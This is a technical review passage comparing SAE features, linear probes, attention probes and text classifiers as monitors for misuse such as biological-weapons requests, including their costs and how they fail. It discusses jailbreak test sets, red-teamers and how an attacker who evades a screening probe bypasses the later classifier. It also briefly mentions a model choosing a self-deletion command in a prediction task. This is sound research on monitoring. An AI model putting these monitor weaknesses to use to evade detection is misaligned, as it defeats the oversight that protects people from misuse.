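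The SAE's residual alone classified prompts about as well as the features did, perhaps because the L1 penalty in the SAE's training left traces of the features behind. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Take a feature whose direction has length 1 and doesn't overlap with any other active feature. If its true strength is s and the SAE gives it strength z, its contribution to the loss is

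(s − z)² + λz.

This is smallest at z = s − λ/2 when s > λ/2. The residual therefore keeps λ/2 of the feature's direction whenever the feature fires, however strongly it fires. This may be small, but a linear classifier can compensate with a larger weight. The residual then records which features were present, and Gallifant and colleagues found that presence alone can be enough for accurate classification.

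SAEs trained with TopK, or with JumpReLU and an L0 penalty, don't shrink strengths in this way, so if this explanation is right, their residuals should classify less well. Alternatively, the synthetic prompts may have been too easy. If many directions in the activations separate harmful from harmless prompts, most representations will score well, and similar scores will be little help in judging which is better.

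Bricken, Marcus and colleagues concluded that features add "significant complexity" and that raw activations are "a strong baseline". They thought raw activations might be better when accuracy matters more than the particular benefits of features. Tillman and Mossing also found that max-pooled features beat raw activations, but they described the gain in the Anthropic experiment as "minor". Their own tests covered harassment, violence, factual errors and film reviews, but not biology.

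### Later work on biological requests

As of December 2026, no later study appears to have measured how accurately a feature classifier detects requests for help with biological weapons. Published monitors for such requests mostly use inputs other than features. Cunningham and colleagues and He and colleagues use probes on raw activations, and *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) screens toxin-design prompts with a fine-tuned text classifier. Results from cyber misuse can't substitute for a biological test, because Alfano and colleagues say extending their cyber probes to biological weapons would require separate training data, policies and evaluations.

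He and colleagues identify a problem with many earlier probes that is likely to affect max-pooled features too. These probes give most weight to a few high-scoring tokens, which in biology produces false alarms when experts use the same terms as attackers. The problem persisted even when the training data included many harmless conversations about biology.

He and colleagues average the probe's scores over windows of 16 tokens, then average the eight highest-scoring windows, so a single alarming word has less influence. During training, they also penalise the probe when its scores vary sharply within a harmless conversation. By contrast, a max-pooled feature can reach its full value on a single token, so a feature classifier must rely on its other features to recognise a harmless context. How well this works in practice is unknown, because none of the methods that He and colleagues compared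 used SAE features.

#### Detecting hazardous topics

One later study did use features to detect biological questions, though only by topic. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, wanted to stop a small model, Gemma 2 2B, from using hazardous knowledge. They selected features that were much more active on papers related to bioweapons than on Wikipedia text. For each question x with T tokens, they calculated

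ρ(x) = (number of tokens on which at least one selected feature fires) / T.

If ρ(x) exceeded a threshold, they edited the selected features to suppress the knowledge. They set the threshold so that 5% of the Wikipedia texts exceeded it.

The test used multiple-choice questions that the model had always answered correctly. The method reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 100% to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed above 99%. The detector evidently separated the two sets of questions well enough to guide the editing.

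The general questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing. The model kept 100% accuracy on the first three and 98% on human ageing, the subject closest to biology. A detector could produce these results by recognising biology, without distinguishing a student from an attacker. The exam questions also don't come from a user whose intent could be judged.

#### Features that fire on ordinary biology

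*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) used SAE features to test whether a model's refusals on biological prompts matched its internal activity. It used Gemma 2 2B and an existing general-purpose SAE, and sorted features into categories such as "hazard" and "refusal" by how much their activation differed between prompts of different risk levels. The project took one weekend, and DeLeeuw describes the evidence as preliminary.

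The supposed refusal features were active on 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts that the model went on to answer. DeLeeuw suggests that these features may detect biology in general. On inspection, many of the selected features represented ordinary technical or governance vocabulary. When DeLeeuw calibrated the audit's main score on differently framed prompts, harmless prompts scored as more worrying than hazardous ones.

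The audit does not report a classifier's accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with the Anthropic experiment. It does show how easily a feature can get a misleading name. A feature that separates harmful from harmless prompts in a small sample may be responding to their subject or style rather than to harm. Finding out requires testing it on a large set of harmless biology questions.

### Detecting hazardous proteins

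Detecting misuse of biological design models is a different problem because a protein model may receive a structure or an amino acid sequence instead of a question in words. Its monitor must judge whether the protein is dangerous, which is not direct evidence of what the user intends. A vaccine researcher may have good reason to work with a toxin, and someone seeking a weapon may ask a chatbot for practical help without giving it any sequence.

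In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) trained SAEs on two protein models: RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins by gradually removing noise from a structure, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts the shape a sequence folds into. They collected toxins and other virulent proteins and matched them with harmless proteins of similar length. For RFdiffusion3, they added a little noise to known structures and had the model rebuild them. This imitates what happens inside the model when someone designs a new protein around an existing one, but it doesn't test genuinely new designs.

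They averaged activations over each protein and trained logistic regressions on the raw activations or the SAE features. Both versions used an L2 penalty, which avoids one complication of the Anthropic experiment.

Related proteins, like similar synthetic prompts, could inflate test scores if they appeared in both the training and test data. Proteins with a common ancestor tend to have similar structures, so a classifier could recognise a family of toxins without learning anything about toxicity that applies to other families. Yu and Olson therefore grouped proteins whose sequences were at least 30% identical and kept each group entirely in either the training or the test data. At one early layer of RFdiffusion3, this reduced AUROC on raw activations from 0.72 with random splits to 0.59.

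With related proteins kept together, the average AUROCs were:

| Model and layer | Protein dataset | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion3, block 6 | SafeProtein | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| RFdiffusion3, block 8 | SafeProtein | 0.718 | 0.699 |
| RFdiffusion3, block 12 | SafeProtein | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| RoseTTAFold3, block 12 | SafeProtein | 0.738 | 0.706 |
| RoseTTAFold3, block 16 | SafeProtein | 0.776 | 0.758 |
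| RoseTTAFold3, block 12 | ToxinPred3 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| RoseTTAFold3, block 16 | ToxinPred3 | 0.803 | 0.820 |

Features did better than raw activations in four of the seven comparisons and worse in three. The highest score, 0.848, came from features at block 12 of RoseTTAFold3, against 0.807 for raw activations. Yu and Olson suggest that features help most where a layer mixes many structural concepts, because the SAE separates them for the classifier. That could explain the gain at block 12 of RFdiffusion3, but at block 12 of RoseTTAFold3 features helped on one dataset and hurt on the other.

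The differences are also small compared with the variation between the five data splits over which each score is averaged. At block 12 of RFdiffusion3, the feature classifier's scores ranged from 0.717 to 0.982, and without the highest they would average 0.776. The raw classifier may also have scored high on that split, so excluding it for the feature classifier alone would be unfair. Still, with about 55 proteins in each test split, a lead of 0.054 is weak evidence that features are better.

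Features may still be useful for explaining a flag. Some single features separated virulent from harmless proteins with AUROCs above 0.8, and Yu and Olson could map these features' activation strengths onto individual amino acids. In a viper neurotoxin, the three positions where the best feature fired most strongly were all in one helix, and the same positions stood out when they repeated the run. Existing classifiers that read only the sequence don't provide this position-level information. One has a reported AUROC of 0.92, but on a different dataset, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

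### Screening genomes with Evo 2

The evidence for features is weaker still in a study of DNA. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) used Evo 2, a model trained to predict DNA sequences, to look for genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or help them cause disease. The method is intended for screening metagenomic samples, which contain DNA from many organisms at once.

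The researchers paired nearly every resistance gene with another gene of similar length and chemical composition from the same genome, to prevent the probes from relying on irrelevant differences. A linear probe on Evo 2's activations detected resistance genes with an AUROC of 0.888, and an attention probe reached 0.977. The two probes had different training objectives, so attention may not account for the whole improvement. For virulence genes, a linear probe reached 0.833.

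The researchers did not build a comparable classifier from SAE features. They took an existing SAE with 32,768 features, averaged each feature's strength over a stretch of DNA, and looked for features that differed between groups of genes. Two features were consistently stronger on genes for resistance to macrolides, a class of antibiotics. The researchers selected these two features from the same data they used to display the features' strengths, so a test on new data is needed to show whether they are useful detectors.

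Guntoro and colleagues found the probes more consistent than the SAE features, but caution that the comparison was not like-for-like. The probes were trained directly on labelled examples of the target genes, whereas the SAE was trained on other data and reconstructed short DNA fragments especially poorly. Its squared reconstruction error on these fragments was about a quarter of what an all-zero reconstruction would give. An SAE trained on similar fragments might do better.

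The resistance genes in this study came from bacteria in chicken guts and on human skin, where resistance occurs without deliberate engineering. Detecting such genes, even accurately, is therefore not the same as detecting misuse.

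## Do features beat a plain linear probe?

Feature classifiers usually don't beat a plain linear probe. In the broadest comparison, of 113 classification tasks, adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In the test closest to misuse monitoring, a linear probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, and feature classifiers did worse on unfamiliar data. Features did better in one study of content moderation and another of personal data. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies combined information across tokens and how strong their baselines were.

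### Harmful intent behind unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help with a practical task. They chose detecting harmful intent in user requests that are disguised in ways the classifier has not seen before, because they expected features to do better there than a linear probe. A linear probe has thousands of weights, which could fit accidental patterns in the training data. They hoped that a classifier limited to a few features would have to rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, which should still apply when the data change.

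The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. A jailbreak is text meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. They still labelled these requests harmful, even if the jailbreak worked. They also put harmful-sounding text inside innocuous tasks, such as counting its words, and labelled the result harmless. A classifier that relied only on alarming words would get these examples wrong.

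Training used four jailbreaks and two innocuous tasks. The out-of-distribution test used two other jailbreaks, two other innocuous tasks and different sources of requests, including prompts that models often refuse by mistake. Where the researchers had jailbreaks of varying strength, they trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder. The dataset had 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

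The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single features did much worse. Classifiers with five or more features closed most of the gap, and those with about 20 were nearly perfect on the training and validation data. Out of distribution, they did worse than the linear probe, although the researchers had predicted they would do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap, although the best single feature from these SAEs came close to the linear probe in some cases.

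The linear probe scored so high on this test that features could at best have tied with it. The researchers had used SAE features to find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned those differences and done worse on new data.

The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this experiment. They also cite other groups' disappointing results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour, and work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deception better than feature classifiers did.

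### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

With plenty of clean labels, a linear probe should be hard to beat, because the labels show directly which direction in the activations to use. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore looked for situations in which the labels are a poor guide. Their 113 tasks ranged from telling whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page to telling whether one sentence follows from another. They made these tasks harder in four ways:

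- They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- For eight tasks, they tested on data that differed from the training data, such as translated prompts.

The baselines were five ordinary methods applied to raw activations, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, the researchers picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then repeated the procedure with feature classifiers added to the options. The change in test AUROC in this "quiver of arrows" test, as they call it, is what a developer would gain from having an SAE.

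Picking the better method on validation data guards against a common mistake, which is to pick it by test score. Suppose features and raw activations both have a true AUROC of 0.85 on every task, but each measured score is off by a few hundredths at random. Features will then score higher on about half of the test sets, and the average of the higher scores will be above 0.85. A developer could not get this improvement, because they have to choose a method before seeing the test results. In a blog post about the paper, first authors Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels say this misled them at first. Features had seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets, but the two could not reliably pick the better method from validation scores.

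Under ordinary conditions, the procedure selected features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it selected them for up to 40 tasks, again with no meaningful improvement. The validation set was not reliable for choosing between methods when data was mislabelled or shifted, so the researchers compared one feature classifier directly with logistic regression. Features had no advantage with mislabelled data and often did worse with shifted data. Across eight SAE designs, the newer ones scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

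These averages cover very different tasks, so features may still help on some of them. But a developer would need to know in advance which ones, and validation scores did not identify them.

### Two studies in which features did better

OpenAI's Tillman and Mossing got more favourable results. They tested features from their GPT-4o SAE on four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, detecting wrong answers to factual questions, and judging whether film reviews were positive. The harassment and violence tasks used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for OpenAI's moderation categories. Max-pooled features beat a linear probe on the last token at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers, but did worse than the probe on film reviews when training data were scarce.

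The study also tested a third method, the prompted probe. It adds a question after the passage, such as whether the passage contains harassment, and applies a linear probe to the prompt's last token. The question leads the model to gather the relevant evidence at that token. Prompted probes needed the fewest labelled examples, and with more data they performed about as well as features. Combining the two methods added little, which suggests that both solve the same problem of evidence being scattered across the passage.

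A prompted probe takes more computation, because the model has to process the passage again along with the question. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend prompted probes when the extra computation is feasible and features otherwise. However, in two of four tests on a different language or format, features did worse than last-token probes that had performed equally well on familiar data. Prompted probes matched or beat last-token probes in all four tests.

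Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports the strongest result for features, from its work with the Japanese company Rakuten. The classifiers had to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in users' messages. To avoid training on customers' private data, Goodfire trained them on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. Of all the probes, the feature classifier found the most personal data in the real messages. It also beat attention probes that Goodfire had tuned extensively. A small text model trained for the task matched the feature classifier on one measure and beat it on another.

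Goodfire compared a random forest on the features with boosted decision trees on the raw activations, so this was not a comparison with a plain linear probe. Both classifiers are built from decision trees, which suit features better than raw activations. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, but kept only the best classifier for each kind of input. If it made that choice on synthetic data, it could have rejected a linear probe that would have done better on real messages. One of the attention probes took SAE features as input and still did worse than the random forest, so the type of classifier mattered as well as the features.

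Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier ones. The change from synthetic to real data may have been larger than the shifts in other studies. Its dictionary also had only eight features per activation dimension, compared with 32 in most earlier work, and a larger dictionary may split one concept into many narrow features. Much of the text was in Japanese, and the features did not outperform raw activations on English-only data from the training distribution. Goodfire is a vendor describing its own product, and the real messages are private, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

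Goodfire's result gets weak support from spam experiments by Tyagi and Heimersheim, who trained classifiers on a few real spam emails and a growing number of synthetic ones. Feature classifiers kept improving even when the total number of spam examples was 10 or 20 times the number of real ones, whereas the gains for linear probes tapered off. In the bioweapons experiment, however, feature classifiers trained on synthetic prompts lost their small lead when tested on prompts written by people.

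### Pooling and the attention probe

The studies also differ in how much of the text each classifier could use:

| Study | Task | Feature classifier | Baseline on raw activations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent with unfamiliar jailbreaks | 1 to 50 features | Linear probe | Linear probe better out of distribution |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 varied tasks | 16 or 128 features at the last token | Five methods at the last token | No consistent gain from features |
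| Tillman and Mossing | Moderation, factual errors, film reviews | 1,000 max-pooled features | Linear probe at the last token | Features better except on film reviews |
| Goodfire | Personal data, token by token | Random forest | Boosted trees and attention probes | Features better on real messages |

In the OpenAI study, the features came from the whole passage but the unprompted linear probe used only the last token, so access to the earlier tokens could account for the gain.

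Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much access to tokens other than the last one matters. When both the features and the baselines used only the last token, features beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the features while leaving the baselines at the last token raised this to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers added an attention probe to the baselines and used validation data to choose between pooled and last-token versions on each side. So more than half of the apparent gain came from access to the other tokens. The pooled comparison used 60 randomly chosen datasets, so the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% reflects only a handful of datasets.

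An attention probe is a fairer baseline because it can give most of the weight to the few tokens that indicate harm. Suppose a request has 200 tokens, of which one scores 6 for harm and the rest score 0. A linear probe averaged over the tokens scores 6/200 = 0.03, which is easy to miss. A probe on the last token scores 0 unless the model has carried the evidence forward to that token. An attention probe that gives the harmful token a weight of 0.9 scores 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

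An attention probe has to learn which tokens to weight from the labels, whereas max-pooling needs no training. This could give features an advantage when harmful examples are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that attention probes had lower AUROCs when trained on a few spam emails and many ordinary ones, though they often caught a high share of spam when trained on balanced data.

A lack of pooling can't explain the DeepMind result, because Smith and colleagues max-pooled their features. They suspect that attention probes would also have done well on their task.

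### What the SAE loses

Another explanation is that the SAE discards information the classifier needs. To test this, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, ĥ, and compared them with probes on the original activation, h. The reconstruction contains the contribution of every active feature, so selecting too few features can't explain any loss of accuracy.

| SAE | Loss on training data | Loss on familiar test data | Loss out of distribution |
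|---|---|---|---|
| Original *Gemma Scope* SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss in AUROC was negligible on familiar data but large, for a task this easy, out of distribution. The linear probe on h ranked a harmless example above a harmful one in about 1 of every 1,000 pairs, and a loss of 0.048 raises that to about 1 in 20. Familiar requests probably contain many overlapping signs of harm, so losing some makes little difference. An unfamiliar jailbreak may remove or disguise the signs that survive in the reconstruction.

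Chat training reduced this loss by only about a fifth but closed about half of the gap between feature classifiers and the linear probe. It therefore seems to have helped mainly by producing features that matched the task better, and less by preserving more of the activation.

### Can features learn anything that a linear probe cannot?

A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the result was to be expected. The SAE computes its features from the activation and loses some information in the process. If the computation is also "basically linear", a classifier trained on features can learn only a subset of the functions that a linear probe can learn. Features could then help only if this restriction happened to stop the classifier from learning the wrong thing.

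For reconstructions, this is nearly true. Since ĥ = h − r, where r is the reconstruction error, a linear probe on the reconstruction computes

w · ĥ + b = (w · h + b) − w · r.

This is the score of an ordinary linear probe minus an error term that shrinks as the reconstruction improves.

For features, the argument fails, because the rule that sets weak features to zero is not linear. Suppose that one direction in the activations has the value −2 for cyberattack requests, 0 for harmless requests and 2 for bioweapons requests. A linear probe that reads only this direction must give steadily higher or steadily lower scores along it. It ranks one harmful group above the harmless requests and the other below them, so with equal numbers of each its AUROC is 0.5. Two ReLU features can do better:

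| Request | Position x | ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(−x − 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bioweapons | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum separates both harmful groups from the harmless one. The features contain less information than x, since they have the same values at x = 0 and x = 0.5, but they put the useful part in a form a linear classifier can use. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes on features of this kind for the same reason. According to the paper, ReLU gives the probe a curved boundary in activation space instead of the flat boundary of an ordinary linear probe.

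The extra flexibility may not matter much in practice, because a linear probe on real activations has thousands of other directions to use. Smith and colleagues had 4,046 training examples, and each activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers. With so many numbers per example, a linear probe can fit almost any assignment of labels to the training examples, unless the activations line up in some special way. The difficulty is finding a boundary that also works on new data, where a curved boundary is not necessarily better.

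The activation function may not do much of the work either, since removing it made little difference to Tillman and Mossing's max-pooled features. Without it, each feature's score is e_i · h + b_i, and a classifier that reads one token computes

Σ β_i (e_i · h + b_i) + β_0 = (Σ β_i e_i) · h + constant,

which is exactly a linear probe. In that case the reader's argument is correct. Max-pooling changes this, because taking a maximum is not a linear operation either, and each feature can take its value from a different token. In that study, then, the advantage of features over a last-token probe seems to come from pooling in a suitable set of directions.

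### Is harmful intent one concept or many?

Few-feature classifiers work best when the concept is simple. If a dictionary had a single clean feature for harmful intent, a monitor could use that feature alone. Smith and colleagues found no such feature, and they offer several possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. It may be simple, but the SAE may have learned it badly or missed part of it. Or the dictionary may represent spurious patterns just as cleanly as real signs of harm, in which case limiting the number of features would not steer the classifier toward the real ones.

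A short calculation shows how costly the limit could be if the evidence is spread thinly. Suppose that there are n independent signals, each normally distributed, and that each is higher for harmful requests by δ standard deviations. The best linear classifier adds them up, and its AUROC is

Φ(δ √n / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 signals and δ = 0.44, the AUROC is 0.999. A classifier limited to 20 of these signals has an AUROC of only 0.92.

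This can't be the whole explanation, because about 20 features were enough for near-perfect scores on familiar data. The familiar examples must have contained some strong signs of harm that were weaker or absent in the new ones. A linear probe may perform better after such a change because it can also use many weaker signals.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when detecting a different concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. On familiar data, the best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8, against 0.9 for a linear probe. Both were inconsistent on other datasets. The linear probe did badly on questions about celebrities, where a few features did well, but the features did badly on yes-or-no questions. Using more features raised accuracy on familiar data but did not improve on the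 best single feature on the other datasets.

Heindrich and colleagues also found that the dictionary contained good features for some of the datasets on which the selected features had failed, but these were not the features that looked best on the training data. Developers of a misuse monitor would therefore need a better way to choose features, not just a better dictionary.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks questions whether such experiments test SAEs at all. He expects that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, a classifier with a few features might not generalise much better than a linear probe. He thinks these experiments test the more general hypothesis that classifiers work better on new data when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. He thinks a fairer test of interpretability would be for people to use their understanding of the features to choose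 which ones to include. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so a clear gap still counts against SAEs, whatever its cause.

The reader who made the subset argument also suggested that a model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the benchmark's. A feature could track the model's concept accurately and still get some of the benchmark's labels wrong, whereas a linear probe learns the benchmark's concept directly. These errors may not count against the SAE as a tool for understanding models, but they still matter to the operator of a misuse monitor, who needs to enforce a particular policy whether or not the model represents it as a single concept.

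### Harder tests in 2026

The same reader suggested that a fairer test would be to predict what the model does next, since the model's own concepts are relevant there. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues ran several such tests in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (2026). They compared linear probes, attention probes and max-pooled feature classifiers on a model's written reasoning, tuning each type of probe over 50 trials. Seven of their nine tasks were yes-or-no classifications that allowed a direct comparison. The main score multiplied the share of positive examples caught by the share of negatives correctly passed, so random guessing scores about 0.25.

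No method was best throughout:

- **Stopping soon.** The task was to predict whether the model would finish reasoning within 100 tokens. All three types of probe had AUROCs above 0.90, even after training on different kinds of problem.
- **Self-deletion.** Gemma 3 27B had the option of a command that, according to its instructions, would delete it. Linear probes and feature classifiers were the best predictors of whether it would use the command.
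- **Following a hint.** The task was to tell whether an answer depended on a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. On familiar data, linear probes scored 0.66, features 0.63 and attention probes 0.60. On a different type of question, attention probes were best, with 0.67.
- **Unusual answers.** Features kept 89% of their score on new data, while linear probes lost the most. But most methods were barely better than guessing on the new data.

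Ivanova and colleagues caution that each task used text from a single model and that most of the tasks don't resemble realistic uses. Still, features showed no consistent advantage over linear probes, even where the target was the model's own behaviour. Features weren't consistently worse either, so the clear gap in the DeepMind experiment may be specific to that task.

Linear probes look weaker in other work from 2026. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested linear probes for harmful requests on models from four families. On a separate set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that merely sounded harmful. The threshold may be part of the problem, since a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. AUROC doesn't reveal a badly placed threshold because it doesn't depend on any single threshold.

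The study did not test features, so it is unclear whether they would have raised fewer false alarms. The earlier comparisons don't settle this either, because Smith, Kantamneni, Tillman and their colleagues all relied mainly on AUROC, and some of their test sets are too small to measure low false-positive rates. Tillman and Mossing's harassment test, for example, had 373 negative passages, so a single false alarm would give a rate of 0.27%.

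In an October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues try to reconcile the conflicting results on classification. Gallifant and colleagues reported gains from features, but their baseline on raw activations used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues saw much of the apparent gain disappear once they added attention probes. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline clearly matters, but warn against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, since both studies tested pooled features. The two studies also differed in their data, models, feature selection and classifiers. Only experiments that vary these factors separately could show which matter.

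On the 2026 evidence, a linear probe is still the sensible starting point, but its lead over SAE features is smaller than the DeepMind experiment suggested. When the target is known in advance, as misuse usually is, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe on raw activations and giving any SAE-based alternative the same number of labels. If the evidence may lie anywhere in a long request, that baseline should include an attention probe. They consider an SAE more worthwhile when the same features can serve many questions, when people want to discover patterns they did not think to look for, or when features have been shown to improve cost or precision.

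## How do monitors on internal activity compare with classifiers that read the text?

On requests about biological weapons, a linear probe detects misuse about as well as a small text classifier and takes almost no compute to run. The two make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone. Anthropic used this combination in a system it tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. The system's probes read raw activations, and nobody appears to have tested whether SAE features could replace them.

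### What each monitor reads, and when it can act

An input classifier reads only the request. It can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it has to predict whether the reply would be dangerous. An output classifier reads only the reply, so it can judge the help the model gives, but some harmful replies look harmless without the request. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 used one of each, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that attackers could exploit the separation. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the request first and then uses it as context to judge the reply as the model writes.

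An operator can also add a question to the end of the conversation, such as whether it contains harmful biological information, and measure the probability the model assigns to the answer "harmful". This requires no training, and the operator can change the policy by rewriting the question. However, an attack that misleads the model about the request may also mislead it when it answers the question.

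A probe can use as much of the conversation as an exchange classifier, because the activation at each token of the reply can carry information about the request and the reply so far. But each probe works on only one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (2026) explains that activation patterns differ across models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one. A text classifier can, at least in principle, monitor a new model without retraining.

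| Monitor | What it reads | Extra computation | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Request | Separate model reads the request | Before the reply |
| Output classifier | Reply | Separate model reads the reply | During the reply |
| Exchange classifier | Request and reply | Separate model reads both | Before and during the reply |
| Asking the model | Everything before the question | Main model processes the question | After the question |
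| Linear probe | Activations | Almost none | At every token |

Timing matters most when a model can use tools, because some harm is irreversible. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give the example of stolen data, which nobody can recall once the model has sent it. They count a detection as successful only if the monitor's first flag comes after the model has committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieves the attacker's goal. A text classifier that waits for complete messages has fewer chances to flag misuse in time than a probe that scores every token.

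Even a probe can flag misuse late, depending on how the operator runs it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe can stop the reply before the next token, but the reply has to wait for each score. An asynchronous probe adds no delay, but the model may write more text before the flag arrives.

A probe on a model's internal activity takes far less computation than a text classifier. In an example from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 numbers per layer, takes about 377,000 operations per token. A text classifier with four billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

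Running a probe alongside a model slows the system more than you would expect from the probe's computation alone. Alfano and colleagues held back each token until their probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, this reduced the system's output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to its own GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, but the system then needed five GPUs instead of four.

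### How large a text classifier can a probe match?

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared probes on a large Claude 3 model with text classifiers of several sizes. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about making biological weapons and half harmless. Every monitor judged only the prompt, so the probes and text classifiers had the same evidence.

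About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, including kinds of disguise absent from the training data. The other 2,500 came from red-teamers, people who try to break a system's safeguards, and had drawn harmful replies from a model. Many of the harmless prompts sounded harmful.

The researchers scored each monitor by the area under its ROC curve between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, with the rates on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. In an ordinary AUROC, rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis.

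| Monitor | Cost, as a share of the main model | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than a text classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between text classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between text classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than a text classifier costing 25% |

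The costs of the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of the large model confidential.

The first two probes in the table have the same weights and differ only in how they handle a prompt's tokens. Averaging the activations over a long prompt dilutes a short harmful passage. The better probe gives each token a score s_t between 0 and 1 and updates a running average:

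E_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 E_{t−1}

The prompt's score is the highest value E_t reaches. If four consecutive tokens score 0.9 and all the others score 0, E_t rises to 0.84. A single token with a score of 0.9 would raise E_t only to 0.45, so isolated mistakes affect the prompt's score less than sustained evidence does.

The probe after an added question is a prompted probe, like those that Tillman and Mossing tested on GPT-4o.

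The researchers copied the main model's last layer and retrained the copy to classify prompts. The original layer still generates the replies, so the monitor can't affect them. The copy reuses the computation of all the earlier layers, which probably explains why it did so well. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one didn't clearly improve the results.

The partly retrained models had an advantage only on unfamiliar data. On prompts like those in the training set, they had a higher loss than fully retrained models that did equally well on the test. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think starting from a larger model helped the partly retrained models generalise. A developer who compared monitors only on familiar data might therefore have rejected the one that generalised better.

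The study has two main limitations. The red-teamers had attacked other classifiers on other models, without access to these monitors, so the results don't show how well a probe resists an attacker who targets it. The smaller text classifiers might also have done better if their underlying models had been trained on much more data.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off on a broader task, detecting conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned as monitors, and used about a millionth of the computation.

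### Screening with a cheap monitor first

An operator doesn't have to choose between a probe and a text classifier. The probe can screen all traffic and pass only suspicious requests to the text classifier. If the probe costs C₁ per request, the text classifier costs C₂, and the probe passes on a share f of requests, the average cost is

C₁ + f × C₂.

Suppose the text classifier is as large as the main model, so C₂ is 100% of the main model's compute. If a probe uses 0.1% and passes 5% of requests to this large classifier, the total is 5.1%, compared with 7% for a small text classifier that uses 2% and passes on the same share.

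Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared different screens to run before their largest text classifier, which made the final decision. The running-average probe and the single retrained layer worked best. Either one cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing detection. The probe was the better screen when the whole system had to use less than 5% of the largest model's compute.

When a probe screens requests first, the text classifier never sees the harmful ones that the probe misses. If the probe forwards 98% of harmful requests and the text classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Operators therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms. An attacker who can reliably evade the probe doesn't need to fool the text classifier, so testing the text classifier alone is a poor measure of the system's security.

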